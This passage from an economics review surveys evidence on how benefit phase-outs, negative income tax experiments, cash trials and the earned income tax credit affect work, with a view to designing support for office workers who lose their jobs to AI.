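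In *Extending the Final Evaluation Report*, Geyer, Gubits and Wood (2022) find no effect on average earnings through 2019 in either the national group or the volunteer group. During the main test period, average benefits rose by $143 a year (slightly more than 1%) in the national group and by $450 to $500 a year among the volunteers.

A gentler rule can fail to raise earnings even though it gives some recipients a reason to work more. Suppose a recipient is entitled to $1,400 a month and earns exactly $1,350, the 2022 limit for people who are not blind. Under the cliff, a better job would leave her ahead only if it paid more than $2,750. Under the $1-for-$2 rule, $500 of extra earnings would add $250 to her income.

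The second worker earns $3,500 and receives no benefit under the cliff. The new rule gives her $325 a month if her earnings stay the same. She could also cut her earnings to $2,850 and still have $3,500 in total, so she has a reason to work less.

In BOND, more people earned above the limit, but slightly fewer earned more than twice the limit. Both responses also occurred in Moffitt's simulations.

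The mix of recipients likely explains why Norway did better. The phase-out rate does not, because Norway's was higher. Few Norwegian recipients earned above the threshold under the old rule, so few had earnings to cut. In BOND's national group, only 3.6% of people offered the new rule earned enough by 2015 for it to reduce their benefits. The effect of drawing people into work was therefore small enough that higher earners could cancel it out by cutting their earnings.

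Kostøl and Myhre suggest that a $1-for-$2 rule would encourage more work if the government explained it directly to recipients. BOND offers little support for this. Volunteers who got more intensive counseling about benefits and work did not have detectably different earnings from those who got the standard counseling. But counseling differs from a letter about one specific threshold, so a direct explanation might still help.

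A later American trial had much higher take-up but still did not raise average earnings. About 30% of people in its treatment groups used the gradual reduction, according to Mathematica's *Promoting Opportunity Demonstration*. The share who earned substantially above the old limit rose by one percentage point. Participants also had trouble reporting their monthly earnings on time, which is a problem for any program that adjusts payments as earnings change.

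### Losing a benefit in Tennessee and keeping one in Finland

A benefit can reduce work even if it never phases out, because people may no longer need a job to get what it provides. In 2005, Tennessee ended public health coverage for about 170,000 adults in its TennCare program. The program had no strict income cutoff for these adults, and those who earned more paid higher premiums but stayed covered. The case therefore shows what happens when people lose a benefit, not how they respond to a cliff.

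*Public Health Insurance, Labor Supply, and Employment Lock* (Garthwaite, Gross and Notowidigdo, 2013) studies employment after Tennessee ended public health insurance for some adults. It compares Tennessee with other Southern states, and childless adults in Tennessee, who were the most likely to lose coverage, with other adults there. It estimates that employment among childless adults rose by 4.6 percentage points. Almost all of the increase was in jobs of at least 20 hours a week, and most of it was in jobs that came with health insurance. The estimates imply that about 63% of the people who lost coverage were working as a result.

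Later studies cast serious doubt on this figure. *The Employment Impact of the Provision of Public Health Insurance* (Ham and Ueda, 2021) finds that the estimate has wide margins of error and that other data sets give quite different results. The original study used a general survey that did not identify who had lost TennCare. *Chronicling the Loss of Public Health Insurance* (Arenberg and Stripling) links enrollment records to Census Bureau surveys to track the employment rate of the people who lost coverage.

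That rate was 47% in the first half of 2005, just before the cuts, and 46% in the second half of 2007. Their employment rose by 0.6 percentage points relative to other working-age adults in Tennessee (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 2.8), which rules out anything close to 63%. However, the share of employed people working 40 hours rose by about three points. The linked records are the better evidence because they identify the people affected. They suggest that losing coverage led some people who already had jobs to seek longer hours but did not lead many others to take jobs.

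In 2017 and 2018, Finland's national benefits agency, Kela, paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people and kept paying them if they took a job. In the first year, recipients worked about as many days as the comparison group. In the second, they worked about six days more, but the payment's effect that year is unclear because the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for unemployment benefits, a change that affected the two groups differently.

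The Finnish result suggests that a much lower participation tax rate does not by itself get many unemployed people into work. It is weaker evidence about people who have just lost a steady job, because Kela chose participants from people on basic unemployment benefits, while Finnish workers with a solid employment record usually get more generous benefits linked to their old wage.

### What surveys add

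In surveys, many recipients say they avoid benefit cliffs. Bandoch and colleagues cite a May 2025 report from Washington University in St. Louis in which 22% of people on public assistance said they had taken at least one step to avoid losing benefits, such as turning down a raise, refusing a job or working fewer hours. In a Sutherland Institute survey of current and recent recipients in Utah, 43% said they had deliberately limited their household's income. The Utah figure includes people who chose not to marry, so it overstates the effect on work.

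When a worker refuses a promotion, payroll data show only that her pay stayed the same, while a survey can record the refusal and her reasons for it. But a survey can't show what she would have earned without the benefit, and it counts a person who once refused a Saturday shift the same as one who turned down a career. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the rules and refused raises that would have left them better off.

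The survey answers are consistent with small effects on average earnings. If 22% of recipients each gave up 2% of their yearly earnings, the average would fall by less than half a percent, which most studies could not detect. The few who gave up a promotion could still lose a lot, especially if that promotion would have led to others.

### Which results apply to a displaced worker?

None of these studies focused on people who had recently lost a long-held job. The closest comparison is participants with work experience. In Jobs First, women who had earnings nearly two years before the experiment were more likely to keep their earnings below the poverty line. Those without earnings then mostly responded by starting work. In Norway, the response to the gentler rule was strongest among people with more education or work experience and in areas with low unemployment.

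A displaced office worker probably has more ability to respond to incentives, and more earnings to give up, than the average person in these studies. She is also healthier than most disability recipients, whose low employment limits the effect of any change in incentives. Even if she cannot choose her hours, she can stay under a benefit limit by taking a lower-paid job offer over one that would put her above it, as some of the Connecticut women may have done. But the Norwegian results suggest that a lower phase-out rate would do less to bring her back to work where AI has left few suitable jobs.

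A displaced worker may also have no experience with benefit rules. Kostøl and Myhre find that people are especially likely to respond poorly to incentives just after the rules change, and a new program for displaced workers would be unfamiliar to everyone in it. Responses in the first year would probably understate how many people the program eventually draws into work and how many learn to keep their earnings below a limit.

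## What did the negative income tax experiments and later cash trials find?

Between 1968 and the early 1980s, the US and Canadian governments tested a negative income tax in five experiments that enrolled about 10,000 families. Families eligible for the payments worked less than similar families who were not. In the US experiments, the standard averages are a reduction in hours of 5% to 7% for husbands and 13% to 21% for wives and single mothers. Later reanalyses find larger reductions for couples but no reliable reduction for single mothers.

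It is much less certain how much of the response came from the phase-out and how much from the guarantee. Most of the recent cash trials do little to settle this, because their payments don't shrink as earnings rise.

### Five experiments

Each experiment assigned some low-income families to a negative income tax, usually for three years, and left others under the existing rules for comparison. Burtless describes the American designs in *The Work Response to a Guaranteed Income* (1986), and Riddell and Riddell describe Manitoba's experiment, known as Mincome, in *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (2021).

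| Experiment | Years | Families | Who took part | Guarantee, as share of poverty line | Phase-out rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | 1,357 | Urban couples | 50% to 125% | 30% to 70% |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1969–73 | 809 | Mostly couples | 50% to 100% | 30% to 70% |
| Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | About 1,800 | Black families, mostly single mothers | About 75% or 100% | 40% or 60% |
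| Seattle and Denver | 1971–82 | 4,800 | Couples and single parents | About 90% to 135% | 50% or 70%, or a rate that started at 70% or 80% and fell with income |
| Manitoba (Winnipeg site) | 1974–78 | About 1,300 | Couples, single parents and single adults | 50% to 70% | 35% to 75% |

Seattle and Denver tested the most generous plans. These had an average guarantee of about 115% of the poverty line and an average phase-out rate of about 50%, so a typical family could earn more than twice the poverty line before its payment reached zero. By comparison, cash welfare and food stamps together came to 73% of the poverty line in the median state in 1986.

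The first experiment could show little about people entering work. Levine, Watts and colleagues (2005) recall in *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* that its designers wanted to know whether a guarantee would produce "a generation of layabouts", so they started with working couples instead of families on welfare. People who already work full time can respond to a new benefit by working less, but they have little room to work more.

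### Separating the guarantee from the phase-out

The negative income tax experiments offered several combinations of guarantee and phase-out rate so that researchers could measure the effect of each separately. For example, if two groups have the same guarantee but phase-out rates of 50% and 70%, a difference in their hours worked should come from the rate.

The phase-out rate, however, affects both the reward for an extra hour and the amount of money a working family receives. Hum and Simpson (1993), in *Economic Response to a Guaranteed Annual Income*, use a formula that separates the two. For someone who had no benefits before, it amounts to

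*Change in hours = S × change in hourly take-home pay + I × (guarantee + hours worked × change in hourly take-home pay)*

S is the strength of the substitution effect and is positive. I is the strength of the income effect and is normally negative.

Suppose the mother from the earlier sections earns her $28,000 by working 1,400 hours at $20, leaving aside her taxes and other benefits. An $18,000 guarantee with a 50% phase-out cuts her hourly take-home pay by $10. Her benefit, the amount in parentheses, is $18,000 minus $14,000, or $4,000. A 25% phase-out cuts her hourly take-home pay by only $5, and her benefit is $11,000. With the lower rate, she keeps more of each hour's pay but has less need to work. Whether she works more depends on the sizes of S and I.

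To save money, the experiments put more of the poorest families on the least generous plans and more of the better-off families on the most generous ones, because very poor families on generous plans were expensive. Assignment was random only among families with similar incomes, so a simple comparison of two plans partly reflects which families were in them. Researchers could have compared the plans separately within each income group, but the groups were small and the results would have been imprecise. Burtless found no published study that had fully made these comparisons.

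### How much less people worked

In the 1980s, the economist Philip Robins and Burtless each wrote a review that pooled the American results. Hum and Simpson summarize Robins's review, which was published in 1985.

| Reduction in hours worked per year | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robins | 89 (5%) | 117 (21%) | 123 (13%) |
| Burtless | 119 (7%) | 93 (17%) | 133 (17%) |

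For husbands, 89 hours is a little over two weeks of full-time work. The percentages are higher for wives mainly because wives worked fewer hours to begin with. In the original analyses, only the results from Seattle and Denver were clearly larger than chance could explain.

Most men did not change how much they worked. Moffitt reports in *The negative income tax* (1981) that the reduction in work came mainly from a small number of men who spent longer between jobs, since few could shorten their working week.

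The Gary experiment comes closest to the situation of displaced workers. Steel mills there laid off many workers early in the experiment. As jobs returned, people in both the treatment and control groups went back to work, but those with the negative income tax went back more slowly. Moffitt suggests they used the payments as a form of unemployment insurance.

Lower earnings offset much of what the government spent. In Seattle and Denver, couples on the negative income tax received about $2,700 a year more in payments (in 1985 dollars) than couples in the comparison group but earned almost $1,800 less, so their incomes rose by only about $900. Burtless asks whether taxpayers would be willing to spend $3 to raise a poor couple's income by $1.

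### What the differences between phase-out rates showed

Moffitt compares the effects of changing each part of a plan. He takes the midpoint of a range of estimates from the four American experiments:

| Change in weekly hours | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantee higher by $20 a week (1977 dollars) | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Phase-out rate higher by 10 percentage points | −0.3 | −1.2 | +0.5 |

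A higher phase-out rate reduced work among husbands and wives but slightly increased it among single mothers. The usual explanation is that single mothers worked more to make up for the lost benefits. These figures suggest that cutting the guarantee would do more to keep single mothers at work than cutting the phase-out rate, although it would also leave them poorer.

Burtless averages many estimates of the substitution and income effects. When hourly take-home pay rises by 10% and an offsetting change leaves workers no better off overall, the substitution effect increases hours by about 0.9% for husbands, 1.8% for wives and 1.4% for single mothers. A 50% phase-out halves hourly take-home pay, so the substitution effect alone would reduce their hours by roughly 4.5%, 9% and 7%, respectively. These reductions are between 40% and 65% of the total reductions in his review.

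This split is rough and probably overstates the role of the phase-out for single mothers, many of whom already faced a phase-out on welfare. It still suggests that a fixed payment of similar value would have reduced work less.

Cutting the phase-out rate has a different effect on people already in the program, because they also receive more money. A cut from 50% to 40% raises hourly take-home pay by 20%. Based on Burtless's averages, hours would fall by 0.4% for husbands and 0.9% for single mothers, and rise by 1.3% for wives. The estimate for wives ranges from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 3.5%, depending on how he weights the studies and whether he includes New Jersey. These estimates leave out people who start work because of the lower rate and people who enter the program because benefits phase out at a higher income.

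### Dropout, hidden earnings and short trials

Many families left before the experiments ended. In New Jersey, 28% did not finish. In Gary, the sample shrank from 1,799 families to 967, according to Widerquist, who has reviewed the experiments. Families with little to gain from the payments had less reason to keep answering surveys, so those who stayed may not have been typical. Studies disagree about how much this distorted the results. The original New Jersey analysis added to the problem by using only couples who stayed together and missed no more than five of the twelve quarterly interviews, which left about half of those enrolled.

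Some of the reported reduction in work never happened, because people on a negative income tax had more reason to hide their pay than the comparison group did. Moffitt reports that hours among single mothers in Gary appeared to fall by 28%, but that the true figure was probably about 9%. In Seattle and Denver, the drop in wives' earnings almost disappears when researchers use employers' reports to the unemployment insurance system. Hidden earnings still cost the government money, because it pays the same extra benefit whether a recipient earns less or only reports earning less.

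The short duration of the trials had two opposite effects on how much people worked. Levine and colleagues compare a three-year trial to a sale on laundry soap, when people stock up. Taking time off meant losing less income than usual, but only for three years, so people had reason to take more of it then than they would under a permanent program. But people also had reason to cut back less, because three years of payments add less to a family's lifetime income than permanent payments would, and because people need time to adjust.

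In Seattle and Denver, husbands in families on five-year plans eventually reduced their hours by 13%, about twice the reduction in the three-year group. This suggests that the short trials understated the effect of a generous permanent program. However, Burtless also cites evidence that people on three-year plans reacted more strongly to the phase-out rate itself, so short trials may exaggerate the effect of a phase-out while understating the effect of a guarantee. These possible biases matter less for a displaced-worker program that lasts only two or three years.

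### Flawed comparisons in Seattle and Gary

Riddell and Riddell find that single mothers in Seattle assigned to the three-year plans were already working 8 to 15 fewer hours a month than the comparison group before they could claim any payments.

The timing of enrollment may explain this. The entire comparison group entered in December 1970, while the other families joined between October 1970 and October 1971. During that time, Boeing was laying off much of its workforce, and local unemployment reached 14%.

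During the experiment, single mothers on the three-year plans worked about 20 fewer hours a month than the comparison group, but most of that gap existed before the experiment began. After subtracting the earlier gap, Riddell and Riddell estimate a reduction of about 8 hours, which could easily be due to chance.

In Gary, where the steel industry collapsed during enrollment, single mothers in the negative income tax group were about 11 percentage points less likely than those in the comparison group to have been on welfare before the experiment.

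Price and Song had already found in a 2018 working paper that Seattle families with at least two children differed in their work hours before the experiment. Riddell and Riddell do not find that result convincing by itself, because the other characteristics that Price and Song checked were similar. Their own evidence is stronger because the differences persist over nine months and appear in employment, hours and earnings.

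These flaws greatly weaken the standard estimate for single mothers. Burtless's average for this group comes entirely from Gary, Seattle and Denver, and only Denver had a sound comparison group.

### Single mothers who worked more

In Denver, single mothers who had received welfare in every month before the experiment worked about 14 hours a month more if they could claim the negative income tax, an increase of about 35%. The other single mothers, most of whom had jobs, worked about 10 hours a month less, so an average across the two groups hides both responses.

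Because welfare at the time had a federal phase-out rate of 67%, Riddell and Riddell divide the Denver plans into two groups, with average rates of 54% and 70%. The table gives the change in monthly hours, with the standard error in parentheses. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Single mothers in Denver | Plans averaging 54% | Plans averaging 70% |
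| --- | --- | --- |
| On welfare every month beforehand | +20.5 (7.9) | +5.0 (7.4) |
| All others | −13.2 (7.4) | −8.9 (6.6) |

Mothers on welfare worked substantially more only under the plans with lower rates, as one would expect if they were responding to a gentler phase-out. But the standard errors are large, so the difference between the two sets of plans could be due to chance.

Mothers who were not on welfare cut their hours slightly more under the lower rates, perhaps because they received more money. Weighted by the number of mothers in each row, average hours barely changed under the lower rates and fell by about three hours a month under the higher ones.

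It is also unclear how much the reward for work improved. Burtless notes that deductions kept the effective phase-out rate of cash welfare well below the official one, perhaps as low as 30% in the mid-1970s. If mothers in Denver faced a rate that low, a 54% rate was no improvement, and something else must explain why they worked more.

The change was larger in Manitoba, where each extra dollar earned reduced welfare by about a dollar and the negative income tax payment by an average of 57 cents. Single mothers who could claim the payment were 14 percentage points more likely to work, and their hours rose by about 210 a year, or 34%. These estimates come from only 126 mothers, but payroll information that participants had to submit gives almost the same result for employment.

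Many of these mothers were not on welfare, and the 2021 paper could not reliably identify those who were. The 2024 version of *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax*, in the *Journal of Labor Economics*, reports that mothers previously on welfare worked more in both Denver and Manitoba.

The American experiments also let mothers who left welfare keep Medicaid and child care subsidies. A new program that made people give these up would create a cliff that the experiments avoided, and might not have the same effect.

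### A larger response among couples

For couples, the newer evidence points to a larger reduction in work. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, leave out Seattle and Gary because of the problems described above. They restore the New Jersey couples whom the original analysis dropped and add Manitoba records that had existed only on paper, increasing the number of Manitoba couples by 65%, to 821.

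| Reduction in hours worked per year | Husbands | Wives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denver | 173 (10%) | 101 (21%) |
| Manitoba | 123 (8%) | 144 (26%) |
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 35 (not distinguishable from zero) | 86 (36%) |

The Manitoba experiment was previously thought to show that a guaranteed income hardly affects work. Hum and Simpson had estimated reductions in work of only 1% for men and 3% for wives. Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce those results. The earlier study combined husbands with single men, and its sample sizes do not match the experiment's records.

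The 2025 paper deserves more weight because its authors checked their sample against the original files, though no other team has yet published a test of its results in a journal. New Jersey's 36% looks large because few wives there had jobs, but measured in hours it is the smallest of the three reductions for wives.

People spent some of the time on their households. In Manitoba, women who could claim the negative income tax were 27% more satisfied with how their household divided its tasks, and couples reported happier marriages. The reanalysis also rejects the claim that the payments caused divorce. That claim came from a result found only in Seattle, and it had hurt the negative income tax politically in the late 1970s.

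### Cash without a phase-out

Most of the recent trials pay every participant a fixed amount regardless of earnings, so they mainly test the income effect. Recipients' other benefits may still phase out as their earnings rise.

The most informative American trial for this question is by Vivalt and colleagues, who paid low-income people in two states $1,000 a month for three years. According to the summary in Riddell and Riddell's 2025 paper, recipients' labor force participation fell by about two percentage points, and they worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week than the comparison group. Recipients' partners reduced their hours by a similar amount.

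People enrolled in this trial between October 2019 and October 2020, so much of it took place during the pandemic. Both groups lived through the same disruption, which makes the comparison fair, but people may respond differently in a normal labor market. A three-year payment may also have a smaller effect than a permanent one. And the trial tested only the payments, without the taxes that a national program would need.

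Three other American trials during the pandemic tested one-time payments of $500 to $2,000 and found no effect on the outcomes they were designed to measure, such as hardship and mental health. They provide little evidence about how regular support affects work, because the payments were small and many families were receiving other government aid at the time.

In September 2026, Corinth and Mayhew published a review of at least 122 American guaranteed income pilots. A year earlier, Riddell and Riddell had counted about 30 with a randomized design. This suggests that many of the 122 had no randomized comparison group, although the two counts may use different definitions. Because the pilots mostly pay fixed sums, the review can't measure the effect of a phase-out.

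Two recent government trials abroad used a negative income tax, one in Barcelona from 2017 to 2019 and a three-year trial in Seoul that began in 2021. They are better suited to this question than most of the American pilots.

### With and without a phase-out

A rough comparison suggests that payments with a phase-out reduce work more per dollar paid. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, recipients in the trial by Vivalt and colleagues gave up about $1,050 of earnings a year for $12,000 in payments, or 9 cents per dollar. If a partner with the same wage cut back as much, the household gave up about 18 cents. Couples in Seattle and Denver, whose payments phased out, gave up about 67 cents of earnings for each extra dollar they received. If the whole drop in wives' earnings was a reporting error, the figure is about 40 cents.

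The phase-out probably explains only part of this gap. The trials took place about fifty years apart, and Seattle's comparison group was flawed. The two figures also measure different things. A couple earning close to its break-even income might receive very little from a negative income tax and still lose half of any extra pay, so even a slight cut in hours could mean a large loss of earnings per dollar received. But the direction of the gap fits the earlier estimate that the phase-out caused about half the reduction in work.

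The effect of a new phase-out on a displaced worker depends on what support she would otherwise have. If she would have none, the new benefit gives her more money and reduces what she gains by working, so she may be slow to return to work, as participants in Gary were. If it replaces support that she would lose entirely by taking a job, a phase-out of around 50% could make her more likely to take one, as seems to have happened among single mothers in Manitoba. But she may well respond less than they did, because most displaced workers have a recent work history and would look for a job anyway.

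## What does the phase-out of the earned income tax credit do to work?

Most people who receive the earned income tax credit (EITC) seem to work only slightly less because of its phase-out. Married women with little schooling are the main exception. One study estimates that those in the phase-out range worked 3% to 17% fewer hours.

The credit also gives people without jobs a reason to take one, because it pays nothing to people with no earnings. Economists disagree about how many people have started working because of it.

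### The schedule in 2026

The IRS sets these amounts for 2026, and the rates follow from them:

| | Parent of two | Worker without children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase-in rate | 40% | 7.65% |
| Earnings at which the credit reaches its maximum | $18,290 | $8,680 |
| Maximum credit | $7,316 | $664 |
| Phase-out starts, unmarried | $23,890 | $10,860 |
| Phase-out starts, married | $31,160 | $18,140 |
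| Phase-out rate | 21.06% | 7.65% |
| Credit ends, unmarried | $58,629 | $19,540 |
| Credit ends, married | $65,899 | $26,820 |

A single person without children who works full time at $10 an hour earns $20,800, which is already too much to get any credit.

In *The Earned Income Tax Credit at 50*, Bastian (2025) counts 31 states with their own credits, plus Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico. Most states pay a fixed percentage of the federal credit, which also makes the phase-out steeper. A 30% supplement raises the phase-out rate for a parent of two from 21% to about 27%.

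### What theory predicts

For an unmarried parent of two, the predicted effect depends on how much she earns now:

| Earnings now | Another dollar of pay | Predicted effect on work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Adds 40 cents to the credit | More people take jobs |
| Up to $18,290 | Adds 40 cents | Unclear, because the income and substitution effects conflict |
| $18,290 to $23,890 | Changes nothing | Less work, through the income effect |
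| $23,890 to $58,629 | Removes 21 cents | Less work, through both effects |
| Somewhat above $58,629 | Changes nothing | Some people cut their earnings to qualify |

When Eissa and Hoynes (2004) studied the credit in *The Hours of Work Response of Married Couples*, more than 70% of recipients had incomes in its flat or phase-out ranges. In theory, the credit should therefore lead most recipients who already have jobs to work less.

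Even in the phase-out range, the credit makes having a job more worthwhile. At $28,000 of earnings, it raises the mother's effective marginal tax rate by 21 percentage points but lowers her participation tax rate by 23 points.

The prediction differs for a second earner because the credit depends on a couple's joint income. Suppose a married mother of two has lost a $60,000 office job and used up her unemployment benefits, and her husband earns $35,000. The couple earned too much for the credit when both worked, but on his pay alone they get about $6,510. If she takes a $25,000 job, their credit falls to about $1,240. With payroll and federal income taxes, that loss brings her participation tax rate to about 36%. An unmarried mother of two with no other income would gain a credit of about $7,080 by taking the same job.

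For the married mother, the credit works like a negative income tax. Her family gets the largest credit when she earns nothing, and loses 21 cents of it for each dollar she earns.

### Has the credit drawn people into work?

Most studies compare unmarried women with and without children before and after Congress raised the credit. *Employment Effects of the Earned Income Tax Credit* (Schanzenbach and Strain, 2020) summarizes the best-known results. Eissa and Liebman found that the 1986 increase raised single mothers' employment by 2.8 percentage points. Meyer and Rosenbaum estimated that the 1986, 1990 and 1993 increases together raised it by 7.2 points. Hoynes and Patel estimated that the 1993 increase alone raised employment by 6.1 points among mothers without a college degree.

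Kleven challenged these findings in a working paper, *The EITC and the Extensive Margin* (2019). In both the late 1960s and the early 1990s, single mothers were about 14 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force than single women without children. The gap then closed within about five years, and the two groups have moved in parallel since. If the credit closed the gap, its introduction in 1975 and the increases of 1986, 1990 and 2009 should have narrowed it too.

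The journal version, Kleven (2024), reports about 500 estimates using different reforms, samples and methods. Apart from those for the 1993 reform, the estimates cluster around zero, with about as many negative as positive.

Employment rose sharply after 1993, but over the same period states and then the federal government imposed time limits and work requirements on cash welfare, and the economy boomed. Kleven separates these influences by comparing families of different sizes. Relative to single women without children, employment rose by about 10 points among mothers of one child, 15 among mothers of two, 20 among mothers of three and almost 30 among mothers of four or more. The 1993 law gave a mother of four the same credit as a mother of two, so the credit can't easily explain why employment rose more among mothers of four. Larger families were more likely to be on welfare, so welfare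 reform can explain the difference.

Schanzenbach and Strain replied that four of the five federal expansions increased employment. They estimate that each additional $1,000 of maximum credit raised employment by 3.0 to 3.3 percentage points among unmarried mothers with a high school education or less. They can reproduce Kleven's results by making three changes:

- including highly educated women, most of whom earn too much for the credit
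- asking whether a woman worked last week instead of at any time last year
- no longer allowing recessions and booms to affect mothers differently from other women

Kleven answers some of this in a later version. He repeats the main analyses for less educated women and with yearly measures of work, and he argues that Schanzenbach and Strain's estimates imply implausibly strong responses.

The two sides also disagree about states that had not yet reformed welfare when the 1993 increase took effect. Schanzenbach and Strain find a strong rise in employment there. Kleven finds no significant rise after accounting for economic conditions, but Schanzenbach and Strain object that this method removes much of the credit's real effect.

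Even researchers who credit the EITC disagree about how much of the increase in the 1990s it explains. Schanzenbach and Strain's estimates imply that it explains 83% of the rise among less educated mothers of two by 1996. Three earlier studies that Kleven reviews, covering somewhat different groups and years, put its share at about a third.

The range is just as wide when economists express the results as elasticities. AEI's *How sensitive are single mothers work decisions to a change in incentives* defends AEI's own assumption that single mothers respond strongly to incentives. The original studies it lists have an average elasticity of 0.80, which means that a 10% increase in the reward for having a job raises employment by 8%. The estimates it lists from Kleven range from −1.5 to 1.6.

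I find Kleven's case against the largest estimates convincing, mainly because of the pattern by family size. A smaller positive effect is still likely. His estimates capture short-run responses, and Bastian reports that people take four to five years to respond to a change in the credit. But a slow response would eventually have narrowed the gap, and the gap did not narrow outside the 1990s.

The answer also affects what the credit costs. Bastian cites an estimate that its net cost is 17% of the roughly $70 billion the government spends on it, because people who start working pay more tax and draw fewer benefits. If few people start working because of the credit, most of that saving disappears.

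### How much less do people work in the phase-out range?

The largest estimates are for married women. Eissa and Hoynes studied couples in which neither spouse had finished high school and simulated how the expansions between 1984 and 1996 changed their hours:

| Change in hours worked per year | Husbands with jobs | Wives with jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All couples in the sample | 15 to 54 fewer (1% to 3%) | 11 to 81 fewer (1% to 4%) |
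| Phase-out range | Up to 87 fewer (4.7%) | 34 to 241 fewer (3% to 17%) |

The estimates for wives vary widely because two reasonable ways of measuring their response to take-home pay gave very different answers, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A simpler comparison with childless couples suggested that working wives increased their hours by 67 a year. Eissa and Hoynes reject that result, partly because the childless couples had a very different mix of ages.

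Some wives also stopped working or never started. In a companion study, *Taxes and the labor market participation of married couples* (2004), Eissa and Hoynes estimate that the same expansions reduced wives' labor force participation by 1.1 percentage points, and by 2.1 points among those facing the highest tax rates. Husbands' participation rose by only 0.2 points.

Tax returns show little sign that people keep their income just below the level where the phase-out begins. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, finds no spike in reported incomes there. He does find one at the point where the credit first reaches its maximum, but only among the self-employed, who can choose what income to report. Later audit data suggest that most of that spike is misreporting. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, warn that using such spikes to estimate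 how strongly people respond to taxes can depend heavily on assumptions about how people differ.

Employees may respond without producing a spike, as the women in Connecticut did. To detect such responses, Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2012), in *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods*, used the spike in self-employed claimants' reported incomes to measure how well people in each area understood the credit. In 2008, 6.5% of claimants in Chicago were self-employed and reported exactly the income that maximized their refund, compared with 0.6% in Rapid City, South Dakota.

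They then looked at employees, whose wages the IRS can check against employers' reports. Having a first child makes many workers eligible for a much larger credit. Before the birth, wages followed similar paths in areas where people understood the credit well and in areas where they didn't. Afterward, parents in the well-informed areas became more likely to earn an amount that qualified them for a large credit.

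| Earnings elasticity | Phase-in range | Phase-out range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National average | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Best-informed tenth of areas | 0.84 | 0.29 |

At the national average, a 21% phase-out rate would reduce earnings by about 3%, or roughly $800 a year for the mother earning $28,000. In the best-informed areas, the reduction would be about 6%.

These estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else about well-informed areas causes new parents there to earn differently. Kleven considers this a strong assumption when Chetty and colleagues use the same approach to study whether mothers work at all. The assumption is easier to accept for earnings, because the birth of a third child, which brought no extra credit at the time, had no similar effect on them.

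### Why a yearly credit may have a weaker effect

A worker who takes extra shifts in March doesn't see her EITC fall until she files her taxes the next year. By then the smaller credit is combined in a single refund with the child tax credit and any tax she overpaid. Few workers chose to receive the credit in their paychecks when they had that option. In 1989, fewer than half of one percent of recipients did, according to Eissa and Hoynes.

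She also can't know in March exactly how much the extra shifts will reduce her credit, because that depends on her income for the whole year. A monthly benefit with the same phase-out rate would shrink soon after her pay rose, so she could see the connection.

Few recipients understand the schedule. Chetty and colleagues cite interviews with 42 families, of whom 90% had heard of the credit but only two knew they had to earn a certain amount to get the largest credit. People may also pay less attention to the phase-out than to the phase-in. Chetty and colleagues warn that making the phase-out more noticeable could increase its effect on work.

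They also argue that poor understanding does less to weaken the incentive to take a job, since a person only needs to know that working brings a large refund. Kleven disagrees, arguing that someone deciding whether to take a particular job needs to know roughly how much credit it would bring, which depends on where its pay falls on the schedule.

People would probably respond more strongly to a monthly benefit for displaced workers than to the EITC at the same phase-out rate. The 6% reduction in the best-informed areas is a better guide than the national 3%, though even people there receive the credit only once a year. A firm answer would require a trial that paid the same benefit monthly to some people and yearly to others.

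### What a displaced worker would receive

The EITC is poorly suited to a long spell without work. An unmarried person with no earnings all year gets no credit, and unemployment benefits do not count as earnings. Those benefits do count toward adjusted gross income, so they can reduce the credit of someone who worked for part of the year.

Suppose an unmarried mother of two earns $75,000 a year in an office job, loses the job to AI, and does not work again that year. In the last column, she receives $450 a week in unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks.

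| Laid off at the end of | Earnings that year | EITC without unemployment benefits | EITC with them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The previous December | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| April | $25,000 | $7,080 | $4,620 |
| June | $37,500 | $4,450 | $1,990 |
| September | $56,250 | $500 | $0 |

A spring layoff can therefore bring a middle-income family a large credit, but not until the following year. After a December layoff, a family can go the whole next year without a credit, even though it loses more pay that year.

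The date of the layoff also changes the reward for taking a new job. Suppose two such mothers each start a job in September that pays $3,000 a month, and get no unemployment benefits that year. The one laid off the previous December has no other earnings, so her $12,000 of pay earns her a $4,800 credit. The one laid off in April has already earned $25,000, so the same pay reduces her credit by about $2,530.

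A former office worker without children would rarely get the credit. On a $75,000 salary, she would earn more than the $19,540 limit by early April. The credit also has a benefit cliff. Under the IRS rules for 2026, anyone with more than $12,200 of investment income loses the entire credit. A worker who sells shares to pay her bills after a layoff could cross that limit without realizing it.

### A larger credit for workers without children

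Two randomized trials called Paycheck Plus, in New York City and Atlanta, tested a credit similar to the EITC for low-income workers without dependent children. In New York, the credit had no effect on employment in the first year but raised it in the second and third, according to Schanzenbach and Strain. Kleven describes the New York effects as modest and reports no significant effect on employment in Atlanta.

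These trials are the closest thing to a randomized test of the EITC. Kleven calculates that the usual studies of single mothers imply responses about ten times as strong as those in the trials. He also suggests that the real EITC would have a smaller effect than Paycheck Plus, because Paycheck Plus participants probably knew more about their credit. But the trials studied adults without children, who may respond differently from single mothers, so the results can't settle the dispute about the 1990s.

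The trials suggest that a larger credit for displaced workers without children would mainly raise the incomes of those who find jobs. The delay in New York is a problem for a program meant to help people soon after a layoff.

A Canadian experiment offered welfare recipients extra money for up to three years if they found work within 12 months. Kleven reports that the subsidy increased work in the short run but not in the long run. A deadline may therefore get some displaced workers into jobs sooner, but the Canadian result gives little reason to expect more of them to be working years later.

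## What do unemployment benefits and wage insurance do to the reward for a new job?

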